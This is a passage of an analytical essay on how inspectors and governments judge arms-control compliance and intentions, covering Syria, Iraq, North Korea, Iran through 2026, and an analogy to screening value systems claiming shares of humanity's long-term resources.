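The OPCW then tested whether the declaration was complete by taking samples, interviewing officials and comparing their answers with documents. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times in response. By the time the government fell, inspectors had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. Some of the unresolved issues concerned large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared or whose fate nobody could verify. Investigators also found that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined the convention, and in 2021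 the convention's members suspended its voting rights. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists Syria as the convention's example of non-compliance.

Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government let OPCW teams begin work in March 2025. The OPCW said that year that it had information about more than 100 undeclared sites that might have been part of Assad's chemical weapons programme. These leads are unconfirmed, and some of the sites may have had no part in it. Checking them will be hard because Israel bombed suspected chemical sites in the days after Assad fell. But the main accusation was still right, because Assad had given up a great deal but kept enough to go on killing people.

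### Counting the errors

The cases described so far can be sorted by what was true and what the judges concluded:

| | Judged to be violating | Judged to be complying |
|---|---|---|
| Violation existed | North Korea's plutonium, 1992; Libya's nuclear programme, 2003; Syria's reactor, 2007; Syria's chemical declaration, after 2014 | Iraq's nuclear programme, before 1991; most of the Soviet biological programme, before 1989; Libya's hidden chemical shells, 2004 to 2011 |
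| No such violation existed | Iraq's supposed weapons, 2003; Kumchang-ri, 1998; Al-Shifa, 1998 (probably) | South Africa, after 1993 |

Iran is missing because governments still dispute what it intended. Some of the entries are rough. For example, the United States had publicly accused the Soviet Union well before 1989, but did not know how large the programme was.

In the table, judges missed three of the seven real violations (43 per cent) and made false accusations in three of the four innocent cases (75 per cent), but neither percentage means much as an error rate.

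A missed violation enters the table only if someone later discovers it. A programme that closed quietly, with no defectors, would look the same as compliance. War exposed Iraq's programme, a defector exposed the Soviet one, and a revolution exposed Libya's shells. Even after a discovery, outsiders may learn only part of what happened. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points out that nearly everything known about the Soviet programme comes from people in its civilian half, and that the official documents remain secret.

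False accusations can also stay hidden. The United States learned that Kumchang-ri was empty because North Korea let a team in, and it learned that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by invading. If an accused state refuses access and nobody attacks it, the accusation may stand for decades, and people may come to count it as a correct detection.

Suppose that 20 states have secret programmes, and that governments detect 12 and miss eight. Three of the eight later come to light. Governments also accuse ten innocent states, of which only three ever clear their names. A historian who takes the surviving accusations at face value would count 12 + 7 = 19 detected programmes and three missed ones:

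apparent miss rate = 3 ÷ (3 + 19) = 14 per cent

true miss rate = 8 ÷ 20 = 40 per cent

The bottom row of the table also leaves out well over a hundred states that have kept their promises and never been accused of breaking them. Hardly anyone writes about these states. Adding 100 of them to the bottom right-hand box would cut the apparent rate of false accusation from 75 per cent to about 3 per cent.

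The table does show that both errors also occurred outside Iraq. It also shows how each error was found, and so what corrected it. At Kumchang-ri, a visit agreed alongside food aid tested the accusation before anyone had acted on it. At Al-Shifa and in Iraq in 2003, governments attacked before the checking was finished.

### Can anyone read intentions?

Many of these disputes were also about what a government wanted. Froscher borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from Gregory Treverton, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council. A puzzle, such as how much plutonium a reactor can make, can be solved with the right information. Early on, whether North Korea meant to build bombs with its plutonium was a mystery, a question that analysts could frame but not solve.

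Technical clues revealed less about North Korea's intentions than they seemed to. Fuel from the Yongbyon reactor corrodes in storage ponds, so even a purely civilian operator would eventually have had to reprocess it. Yet in the late 1980s people often took a possible reprocessing plant there as a sign that North Korea wanted weapons. CIA papers from those years leaned towards a peaceful explanation or left the question open, but by the end of 1991 American assessments were referring to a "nuclear weapons program" as a fact. Froscher found no new technical evidence in the declassified record to explain the change, and suspects that analysts' wider assumptions about North Korea and the spread of nuclear weapons had shifted.

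In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archival records to study how such judgements form. Her cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. She found that leaders and intelligence agencies looked at different evidence, whereas theorists had expected everyone to watch the same signals, such as a rival's arms build-up or concessions that required real sacrifice.

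Leaders gave great weight to vivid personal impressions and to evidence that fitted what they already believed. After meeting Hitler in 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, thought him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Reagan was also impressed by Mikhail Gorbachev when they met, and his impression was much sounder. Intelligence agencies relied mainly on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count. Advisers who saw the same Soviet behaviour could disagree about whether it was evidence of Soviet intentions.

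Yarhi-Milo explains how leaders and agencies judge intentions but doesn't measure their accuracy, so her work does not show which group deserves more trust. It does suggest that agreement between the two groups is more informative than agreement within either, because they start from different evidence. That advantage disappears if analysts know what the leader thinks and adjust their judgments to match.

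Sebastian Rosato goes further in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), arguing that great powers can rarely be confident that their rivals mean them no harm. Only a few people know what a government intends, and outsiders must judge from speeches, alliances and arms purchases, most of which a patient aggressor could copy. Intentions can also change. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a government's aims will turn hostile, the chance that they stay peaceful for ten years is

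0.95^10 = 60 per cent

even if an observer could read them perfectly today. Rosato also re-examines relationships that people cite as examples of trust, including Britain and the United States around 1900, and argues that mistrust persisted in them.

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and other scholars challenged an earlier version of this argument in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, a 2016 exchange in the journal *International Security*. Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) makes the clearest case for learning from the sacrifices states make. Promises reveal little because anyone can make them. A concession that would badly hurt a state planning an attack reveals more, because such a state is less likely to make it.

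Suppose an observer thinks a rival is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, and that 60 per cent of peaceful states would make a certain concession but only 20 per cent of hostile ones would. If the rival makes it, the probability that it is hostile falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25 per cent

A second, independent concession of the same kind would lower it to 10 per cent, and a third to about 4. In practice the concessions may not be independent, since a deceiver who has made the first may already have planned to make the second.

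Rosato and his critics can both be right, because he is asking how confident a government can be and they are asking how much it can learn. Evidence that lowers the estimated risk from 50 to 25 per cent is very informative. It is enough to reassure a government that would act only above 40 per cent, but not one that would act at anything above 5 per cent. Rosato's pessimism therefore matters most where trusting wrongly even once would be disastrous, and much less where a government can extend trust a little at a time.

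The end of the Cold War is the critics' best example. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, which made a surprise attack on the West much harder. Observers who took this as evidence of peaceful aims were broadly right.

Yet the biological programme was still running. Smithson writes that Gorbachev had approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan for it in 1987. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear. That month, a senior colleague sent Gorbachev a misleading summary of the programme. After that he certainly knew of it, and he repeatedly denied its existence to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister. His concessions on troops and missiles were substantial and sincere, but a government can make such concessions while keeping its biological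 weapons.

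## What does Iran show about acting on a judgement of intention?

On 3 December 2007 the White House published three pages of judgements from a new National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. The American agencies wrote in the first sentence that they had high confidence Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in the autumn of 2003. Two years earlier they had been just as confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. President Bush, whose government was seeking sanctions against Iran, called the new wording "eye-popping".

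Much of the dispute that followed was about a footnote in the published text, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007). The footnote defined a nuclear weapons programme as work on designing and building a weapon, together with secret conversion and enrichment of uranium. This definition left out Iran's declared enrichment, which was growing at a plant at Natanz. Iran could therefore halt its weapons programme, as defined, while openly learning to make the material a bomb needs.

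The other judgements were less reassuring. The agencies had moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a bomb, but they did not know whether it currently intended to build one. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted the whole programme. The agencies also thought only a political decision to give up pursuing a bomb would keep Iran from eventually making one, and that such a decision was "inherently reversible".

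The first sentence overshadowed all this. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared a "great victory", and Bush noted that foreign support for new sanctions faded. The Heritage Foundation's *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* argued that the agencies had buried an "extremely narrow" definition in a footnote and wrongly treated the warhead as the main danger.

Treverton (2013) defends the analysis in *CIA Support to Policymakers* but accepts part of this criticism. The published judgements did not explain that the date of an Iranian bomb depended on how fast Iran accumulated enriched uranium, not on how fast it could design a weapon. The agencies had written them for officials who already knew this. They put the halt first because their new rules required them to highlight any change of view. Bush then published the judgements, partly because he expected a leak. By early 2008,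 according to The Washington Times (2008), intelligence chiefs were stressing that the halt covered only work on a warhead.

In January 2008 Bush told an interviewer, "I believe they want a weapon" (KPBS (2008)). His view was mostly compatible with the estimate, though it sounded like a rejection of it. The agencies had high confidence about what Iranian weapons engineers had stopped doing, while Bush was talking about what Iran's leaders wanted.

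In June 2007, well after the reforms that followed the mistake over Iraq, a nearly final draft of the estimate still concluded that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. The agencies changed their view after new intelligence arrived, and they spent months checking whether Iran had planted it. This counts against another explanation Bush considered, that the agencies had underestimated Iran because they were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake over Iraq.

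American officials kept repeating the finding for years. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the estimate, writes in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that several later reviews confirmed it. But the full estimate is still secret, so outsiders can't check it. Critics also warned that, even if the finding was right, agencies that took four years to learn of a halt might be slow to notice a restart.

### A stockpile without a decision

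The 2015 nuclear agreement made Iran's intentions matter less. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief, so making bomb material would have taken longer whatever its leaders wanted. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made its centrifuges.

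By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained

440.9 × 0.6 = 265 kilograms of uranium-235

or more than ten significant quantities. Most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade was also done. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, an operator has to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60 per cent, but only four more to reach 90.

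On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and presents it as a result of Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors after it was bombed. But the IAEA's own report dates the finding to the day before the bombing, so that refusal can't have been the reason for it.

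American intelligence agencies' judgement had changed little since 2007. In March 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons, and that Iran's long-standing taboo on discussing such weapons in public was eroding. The IAEA reported on 31 May that it had "no credible indications" of a current, organised weapons programme.

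### How close is close?

On 17 June, four days after Israel began bombing Iran, a reporter reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony. "I don't care what she said," he replied. "I think they were very close to having one." An official in Gabbard's office insisted that the two statements were consistent, because a country that is not building a bomb may still be very close to having one. As FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025) explains, it depends on what one measures:

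| Stage | Estimates from before the strikes |
|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | About a week |
| Weapons-grade uranium for up to ten bombs | About three weeks |
| A crude device | Several more months |
| A weapon a missile could carry | Longer, perhaps more than a year |
| A decision to build one | American intelligence had found none |

Those who favoured attacking emphasised the top of the table. Vice President JD Vance argued that Iran had enriched uranium "far above the level necessary for any civilian purpose" while breaking its non-proliferation obligations. He overstated this slightly, since some research reactors, including Iraq's in 1990, have used fuel enriched further than Iran's uranium. But Iran's Tehran research reactor uses fuel enriched to 20 per cent, so Vance's suspicion was reasonable. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the region,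 warned that Iran could "sprint to a nuclear weapon".

The argument for striking does not depend on Iran's leaders having secretly ordered a bomb. If they did give the order, their uranium could be ready before anyone noticed, and the remaining work would be easier to hide than a large enrichment plant. A government that waits for proof of a decision may therefore get it too late. Defenders of the strikes could add that Iran had hidden nuclear work before and that the agencies had been slow to detect the 2003 halt.

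Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said there was no immediate threat that Iran was racing to build a bomb. On this view, the months needed to make a device left time to detect the work and respond. A large stockpile could also be a bargaining chip, or an option that Iran's leaders never meant to use.

People could disagree about attacking even if they agreed about Iran's intentions. Suppose two officials both think there is a 10 per cent chance that Iran will decide to build a bomb within a year. One thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of noticing in time to stop it, and the other thinks the chance is only 30 per cent. The probability of a surprise bomb is then

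first official: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent

second official: 0.1 × 0.7 = 7 per cent

If both would attack only when the risk was above 5 per cent, the second would attack and the first would not.

This also explains how the same judgement of intention could support restraint in 2007 and war in 2025. In 2007 the agencies thought it very unlikely that Iran could make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb before 2010. By 2025 Iran had stockpiled that much, so it would have been much more dangerous if its leaders had changed their minds.

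Trump also made a factual claim about what Iran was doing. When a reporter asked on 20 June what intelligence he had that Iran was building a weapon, he said his intelligence community was wrong. The size of the stockpile cannot establish that.

### From the first strikes to the second war

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but cancelled when the bombing began, and they still have not seen it.

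The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's stockpile. But it continued to admit inspectors to undamaged sites. By late February 2026 they had visited all of them at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

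American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks on 17 and 26 February, and technical discussions were due in Vienna the next week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Over the following weeks the IAEA saw from satellite images that the entrance buildings at Natanz were damaged and that a plant making heavy water, which some reactors use, was severely damaged.

Trump had justified the war by calling Iran an "imminent threat". On 17 March Gabbard's office told the Senate in writing that the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment capacity, and that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild it since. But at a hearing the next day, she said that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and had "maintained intention" to rebuild, according to Al-Monitor's *Gabbard* (2026). CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran had not been planning to give up its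 enriched uranium in the talks.

Iran could have intended to rebuild without doing any work, but it is hard to see how it could have been trying to recover while making no effort. The IAEA could not settle the matter because, without access, it could not tell the purpose of the activity it had seen in satellite images of Natanz and Fordow, another enrichment site. Even the spoken version referred to enrichment, which Iran could intend to restore without intending to build a bomb.

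*Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that intelligence guided the attacks but had little influence on the decision to launch them. The commentary relies heavily on leaks, which often come from officials who lost an argument, but Trump's public dismissal of his agencies supports its claim. In 2003, agencies and leaders mostly agreed about Iraq and were wrong, whereas over Iran the president openly disagreed with his agencies, so better analysis might have changed nothing.

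### After the memorandum

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum that set out broad principles for ending the war (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)), but they did not take place.

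On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, joined Iran in stating that the decision had no legal basis and could politicise a technical matter. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said later that month that Iran was willing to accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

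Fighting continued at a lower level. In early November the United States struck Iranian air defences while Iran was considering Qatari proposals to revive the talks (Associated Press' *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026)). On 13 November the IAEA told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant at Isfahan. It did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

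When the Board met again the following week, Grossi reported that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

By 7 December the talks had stalled, and the United States said it was blockading Iranian ports (ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)). The same day, PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, had said Iranian expertise would make it possible to rebuild the damaged nuclear sites.

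### Losing track of the uranium

Before the attacks, inspectors could use their own measurements, Iran's reports and the plants' operating records to estimate how much enriched uranium Iran had. Some of it may since have been moved, buried or destroyed. The IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but could not tell what the vehicles were doing. The agency aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by December 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for almost 18 months.

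Letting the inspectors back in would not fully repair the break in continuity of knowledge. Suppose they found 400 kilograms of the most highly enriched uranium, all of it at 60 per cent. The missing part would contain

(440.9 − 400) × 0.6 = 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235

which is almost a significant quantity. Iran might say that the bombing had scattered it. Inspectors could look for traces in the rubble, but they would struggle to show that the traces added up to 40.9 kilograms. An honest Iran might therefore be unable to clear itself, and a dishonest one would have an excuse for a shortage.

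The attacks and Iran's conduct both contributed to this loss. The bombing drove the inspectors out and damaged the sites where they had last measured the material. Iran then refused to report what remained or let them back into those sites. Inspectors had also been losing track of Iran's centrifuges since 2021, long before the attacks.

This loss partly offsets what the attackers gained. They destroyed plants that could have enriched the uranium further within weeks. But the stockpile was already so close to weapons grade that even a small hidden plant could enrich it the rest of the way, and inspectors no longer know where the uranium is or how many centrifuges Iran has.

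### Why Iran might refuse

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA blamed the attacks for the interruption of inspections (Najafi's *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025)). In February 2026 Iran told the agency that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. In September it called the expectation of normal inspections "irrational" (PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026)).

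In November Iran added that the United States, as a member of the Board, would learn whatever inspectors found, and that nobody could guarantee the information "would not be used for further attacks". Iraq raised a similar objection in the 1990s, but Iran's fear has a firmer basis because the United States and Israel have already bombed its nuclear sites. They could use an accurate report of the uranium's location to decide where to strike next.

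The IAEA replied that Iran could not make safeguards conditional on an end to perceived threats. It offered to discuss how to inspect the damaged sites, and to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran rather than on site. Iran's decision to admit inspectors to Bushehr also counts against its claim that inspection is impracticable. Iran reported attacks on the site in March and April 2026, one of which damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, yet it let inspectors in at the start of June.

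Still, Bushehr is a power station whose location the attackers already knew. Inspectors would expect to find the missing uranium at the bombed sites and in the tunnels, so the government would want to keep them away whether it was hiding the uranium or afraid of losing it. Iran may also be withholding access to use it in bargaining, as Pezeshkian's offer suggests.

The attacks made Iran's refusal less informative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Iran is hiding material for a bomb, and that a state doing so would refuse inspectors 95 per cent of the time. In peacetime, a state with nothing to hide might refuse 10 per cent of the time. A refusal would then raise the probability of concealment to

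(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 80 per cent

If such a state would refuse 80 per cent of the time after being bombed, the result is only

(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 34 per cent

Iran's silence about how much uranium it has is somewhat more suspicious than its silence about where the uranium is, because disclosing a total would not reveal where to strike. But even a total could encourage another attack if it showed that most of the uranium had survived.

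### What could later evidence prove?

Iran may never have meant to build a bomb, in which case the attack on it rested on a false accusation. Or it may have been planning one without the agencies seeing it, in which case they missed a violation. The Board's finding does not settle which is true, since Iran could have broken its reporting duties whether or not it was planning a bomb.

Future discoveries may not settle the question either, because the attacks could have changed the intentions in dispute. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, suggested that Iran halted its weapons work in 2003 because American forces had just overthrown the governments of two of its neighbours. If he was right, force can make Iran more cautious. But Braut-Hegghammer's account of the Osirak strike shows that an attack can also push a government to start a secret programme. If inspectors someday find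 an Iranian bomb project that began in 2026, defenders of the strikes will say it proves them right, and opponents will say the strikes caused it.

Evidence from before 13 June 2025 would be more useful, such as a dated weapon design or a record of what Khamenei had told his scientists. But it would have to come from Iran's government, which has good reason to publish only what clears it, or from its enemies, who have the opposite incentive. It would also reveal little about what Iran will do now. The American assessment of March 2025 relied on the fact that Khamenei had not authorised a weapon, and the opening strikes of the 2026 war killed him.

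## Is judging a value system enough like judging a weapons programme?

Arms inspectors report on what a government has done and leave its aims for others to judge. A body that divided humanity's long-term resources among rival value systems would have to judge aims, because most claimants would not yet have done anything with the resources they were claiming. The literature on dividing resources this way builds on a much smaller kind of bargain.

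### Trading with people you disagree with

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that she will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty and he will stop eating meat, and each thinks the world is better for the deal. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. Even a supporter and an opponent of gun control can trade. If each plans to give $1,000 to their own side's campaign, they can agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

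The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has given up meat, and spot checks or a deposit he would forfeit could help. She also needs to know that he would not have given it up anyway. No inspection could show this, and Ord points out that Paul may not know himself.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applied similar reasoning to an imagined contest between two movements for control of everything humanity might ever reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitat disappears. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, and victory is worth 100 and defeat nothing, fighting is worth 50 to each on average. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects,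 so a deal that removed the animals they would miss least might be worth 60 to both sides.

Tomasik accepts that such deals would reflect the parties' power, regardless of what would be fair. He also notes that some people would rather gamble than make a deal. Someone who thinks a happy mind's value grows with the square of its size would get only a quarter of the possible value from half of all matter, so a 50% chance of getting all of it would be worth twice as much to them.

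Trade is central to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. They doubt that most people will ever agree on what is best, and think a nearly ideal future is more likely to come from a minority with the right values bargaining with everyone else. In one of their examples, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, and people who want as much wellbeing as possible get every other reachable galaxy. Both groups then have almost everything they want. *Stratified Utopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar arrangement but gives it only about a 5 per cent chance.

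### Who might be refused a share

Strange aims are a poor reason to exclude a value system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, imagines a group of law-abiding people who want to spend their own money making paperclips. He thinks a liberal society should leave them alone, though he would consider it a catastrophic waste if nearly all resources were used to make paperclips. He does not extend this tolerance to sadists who want to use their own land for torture chambers.

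Some people want others to suffer. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, from fanatics, who may think it morally good to inflict it on wrongdoers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people that asked whether, if hell did not exist, humanity should create it to punish evil people for ever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent agreed, confirmed in a separate question that the punishment should never end, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. The figure was 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Agreeing with a survey question is very different from creating a hell, but the post argues that advanced AI could let fanatics act on such wishes. It warns that if they controlled even 1 per cent of the reachable universe,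 they could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

The Order of Redress is an invented claimant whose founding text says that no wrong may go unanswered. Its public teachers take this to mean that wrongdoers should understand what they did and make amends. On a harsher reading, the guilty should suffer for every consequence of their acts, which in practice means for ever. The Order asks for a tenth of the available galaxies, where it wants to run computers that store a record of every known wrong and simulate the minds of those who committed them.

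If the division excludes cruel value systems, members who hold the harsher reading have a reason to teach the gentler one in public. Forethought notes that people already have reasons to profess conventional moral views, since unusual ones attract disapproval and make cooperation harder. The prospect of a tenth of the galaxies would probably be a much stronger reason. A fanatic who considers eternal punishment righteous might still say so proudly, so a screen might exclude candid fanatics while admitting those patient enough to hide their views.

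The other claimants could instead pay the Order to give up the harsher reading. Preventing a hell might be what Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calls a moral public good, something many people want for moral reasons and may all gain from funding together. But payment would encourage a different lie, since a gentle Order might pretend to hold the harsher reading in order to be paid to give it up. Ord similarly warns that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

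### Where the two problems match

What follows is inference from the history of arms inspection, except where it names a writer. The two problems share four features:

| Feature | Arms control | The Order of Redress |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant wants to pass | Iraq wanted relief from sanctions | The Order wants its galaxies |
| The evidence is ambiguous | Centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material | Simulated wrongdoers could make amends or be tortured |
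| The judge may be a rival | The United States wanted Saddam Hussein gone | Other claimants would divide the Order's share |
| Both errors do great harm | Iraq's missed nuclear programme; the 2003 war | Endless torture; a harmless faith shut out of the future |

The problem of the rival judge would be worse for value systems, because the judges could directly take whatever they denied the Order. Suppose a judge considers wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion equally bad, at 1 unit each. The decision threshold for excluding the Order is then 50 per cent. If the judge would also gain half a unit from the Order's share, the threshold falls to

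(1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 + 1) = 25 per cent

although the evidence against the Order has not changed. A judge might not even notice this bias. Forethought describes a related danger in which a majority bans things that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly.

Wrongful exclusion could also harm the judges. *The value of moral diversity*, another Forethought essay, argues that a rare value system may contain an insight that others would accept if someone argued for it well. The Order might be right, for example, that a civilisation owes something to the victims of wrongs that everyone else has forgotten. A claimant may also fight if it is refused. The post on fanaticism does not call for completely disempowering fanatics at any cost, because trying to do so would itself risk conflict.

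### Nothing to weigh

Nuclear inspectors could overcome some of their distrust of Iraq because a bomb needs scarce material that they can measure. The Order would need computers and energy, but so would nearly every other claimant. Carlsmith thinks society will eventually have to deal with people who create suffering in digital minds on personal computers. If he is right, even a very small share of these resources could be enough for cruelty, and inspectors could not tell the Order's two readings apart by measuring its equipment.

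The methods of nuclear accounting therefore do not apply. Biological weapons are a closer but discouraging comparison, since Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet programme until a defector described it. A judge of the Order would also depend heavily on defectors and private papers, and some defectors invent their stories, as Curveball did.

Watching what claimants are willing to sacrifice would help less than it does between states, because an Order that expected a tenth of the galaxies might give up nearly anything it now owns, whichever reading it held.

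### What would count as a violation?

Governments argue about what counts as a nuclear weapons programme, as they did over the 2007 American estimate on Iran, but they start from the text of a treaty they have signed, and advocates of rival value systems have no such text. Tomasik quotes the environmental writer Ned Hettinger, who says that respect for nature "includes painful killings for the purpose of life support". An animal welfarist might say that this value system prizes suffering. A deep ecologist could answer that welfarists would destroy most of the living world, and each could sincerely vote to exclude the other's value system.

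Carlsmith concedes that no neutral rule will settle such cases. Deciding what to tolerate means taking a stand, probably one based on particular human values. The Order is a hard case because even its gentle reading involves pain. If the Order simulates a murderer and makes him understand what he did, he may suffer terribly. Until the judges agree on whether the rule forbids that, no test can be right or wrong about the Order, so the error rates used in arms control have no meaning here.

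Once they agree, the arithmetic of false alarms matters more than it does for weapons, because the prior could be almost anything. *The value of moral diversity* considers "destroyers", people who would wreck much of the universe's value if they could, perhaps by setting off a physical catastrophe. Its author's admitted guess is that they make up between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people. Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of violators and gives false alarms for 5 per cent of everyone else. If the rule excludes only destroyers, and one person in 10,000 is a destroyer, the probability that an alarm is correct is

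(0.0001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.05) = 0.2 per cent

If the rule excludes everyone who would create a hell, and the survey is a fair guide, the prior might be 12 per cent. The same alarm would then be correct

(0.12 × 0.9) ÷ (0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.05) = 71 per cent

of the time. The narrow rule would produce over 500 false alarms for every destroyer it caught. The broad one would be right more often, but it would exclude about one person in nine even if the test never raised a false alarm.

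### Claimants who do not know their own aims

Saddam Hussein knew that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, even if many of his officers did not. The Order's leaders may not know which reading they would act on, because they have never had the power to carry out either. *Stratified Utopia* raises a similar doubt about introspection. Its author feels indifferent to the size of the universe when considering it abstractly, but suspects that a real decision about distant galaxies might bring out different values.

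Further thought may not bring members of the Order to agree. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. People who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Two sincere members could likewise start with the same text and end with opposite readings.

This weakens the lessons about deception. Inspectors caught North Korea in a lie because the true history of its plutonium contradicted its declaration. If the Order honestly describes its aims as gentle and turns cruel a thousand years later, there was no lie to catch, because its declaration could be correct about everything its members now believe and still leave out what they will come to want.

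A group can also come to hold values that it first professed insincerely. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against polygamy. Forethought notes that most Mormons now disapprove of it. A judge in 1890 could reasonably have suspected that the church was only trying to protect itself, but would have been wrong to assume that its new position would never become sincere. Pressure to pass a test might therefore make the Order gentler as well as less honest.

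The Order may not have a single view either. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* stresses that even fanatical movements contain true believers, opportunists and people who simply go along with the group. Suppose nine in ten members hold the gentle reading. Excluding the Order would wrong most of them. But if it gets a tenth of the galaxies and its cruel members control a tenth of that, they have

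0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent

of everything, the share that worries the post's authors. This makes one lesson from Iraq more important, that outsiders cannot treat everything they find as the leader's policy. A state at least has a government that can sign an agreement and punish officials who break it. A value system may have no one who can do either, and a new prophet could found a rival Order next year.

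### No second inspection

States can usually correct some of their mistakes about weapons by lifting sanctions or sending another inspection team, as the United States did at Kumchang-ri. A mistake in granting distant galaxies might be impossible to correct. Tomasik calculates that a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, would need 55 million years to hear from its most distant members and another 55 million to send back its decisions. He also asks what would stop a galaxy from destroying any inspectors who came. Even a powerful neighbour that discovered cruelty might be unable to stop it, because defending a galaxy may be much easier than conquering one.

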